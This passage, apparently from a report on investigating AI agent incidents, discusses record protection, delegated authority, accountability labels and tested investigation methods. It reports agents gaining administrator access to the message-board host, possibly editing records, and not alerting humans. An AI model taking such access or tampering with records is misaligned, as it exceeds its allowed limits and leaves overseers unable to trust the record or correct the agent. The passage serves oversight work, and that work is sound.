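Records also need protection from the agents they describe. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted the message board. OpenAI made the copy that METR analysed on 20 July, so agents could have edited or deleted messages before then. METR thinks this is unlikely, because the agents had little reason to do it, but can't rule it out. Continuous copying to a system that agents couldn't write to would have shown whether they had changed any messages.

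Investigators also need to document their own work, including the instructions each analysis agent received, the records it opened, and the findings it rejected. A second team could then discover, without repeating a search for deception, that the agents had been asked to look only for deception of humans.

### Authority and accountability

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a person or agent that delegates a task also transfers some authority and responsibility, so both sides need clear roles, clear limits, and a way to establish how far they can trust each other. For example, an agent reviewing transcripts might have permission only to open one batch. Neither it nor any sub-agent it created could change a system or start a repair.

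Accountability is harder to arrange, because a company can't discipline an analysis agent or ask it to testify. A person has to answer for each finding, even if no person had time to check it. METR dealt with this partly by attributing some statements to the agents, writing, for instance, that "an analysis agent claimed" to know why other agents hadn't alerted humans. Investigators could label every finding, using phrases such as "a person read the passage", "a program confirmed the command" and "an analysis agent reported this", so that readers could see how much of the report rested on unchecked work.

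Both frameworks are conceptual, and neither includes an experiment showing that investigators who follow it reach better conclusions. Other studies have tested some of their components. Fuller records helped the fault-finding agent in Chen, Wang and colleagues' study, and explicit stop labels worked in the office tasks studied by Sun, Wang and colleagues.

METR's proposal has been partly tested. Anthropic was able to rerun the model involved in its PyPI incident, and the reruns overturned its first explanation of the model's behaviour. This is good evidence for letting investigators run the model, though Anthropic's own researchers did the reruns and an outside team might find it harder.

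Nobody appears to have tested labels that show how each finding was checked, but an experiment would be simple. Researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same AI-written findings with planted errors, label the findings for only one group, and count how many errors each group catches. The labels might help by directing attention to the unchecked findings. They might also make reviewers trust findings marked as checked by a person too much, so some of the planted errors should be in those findings.
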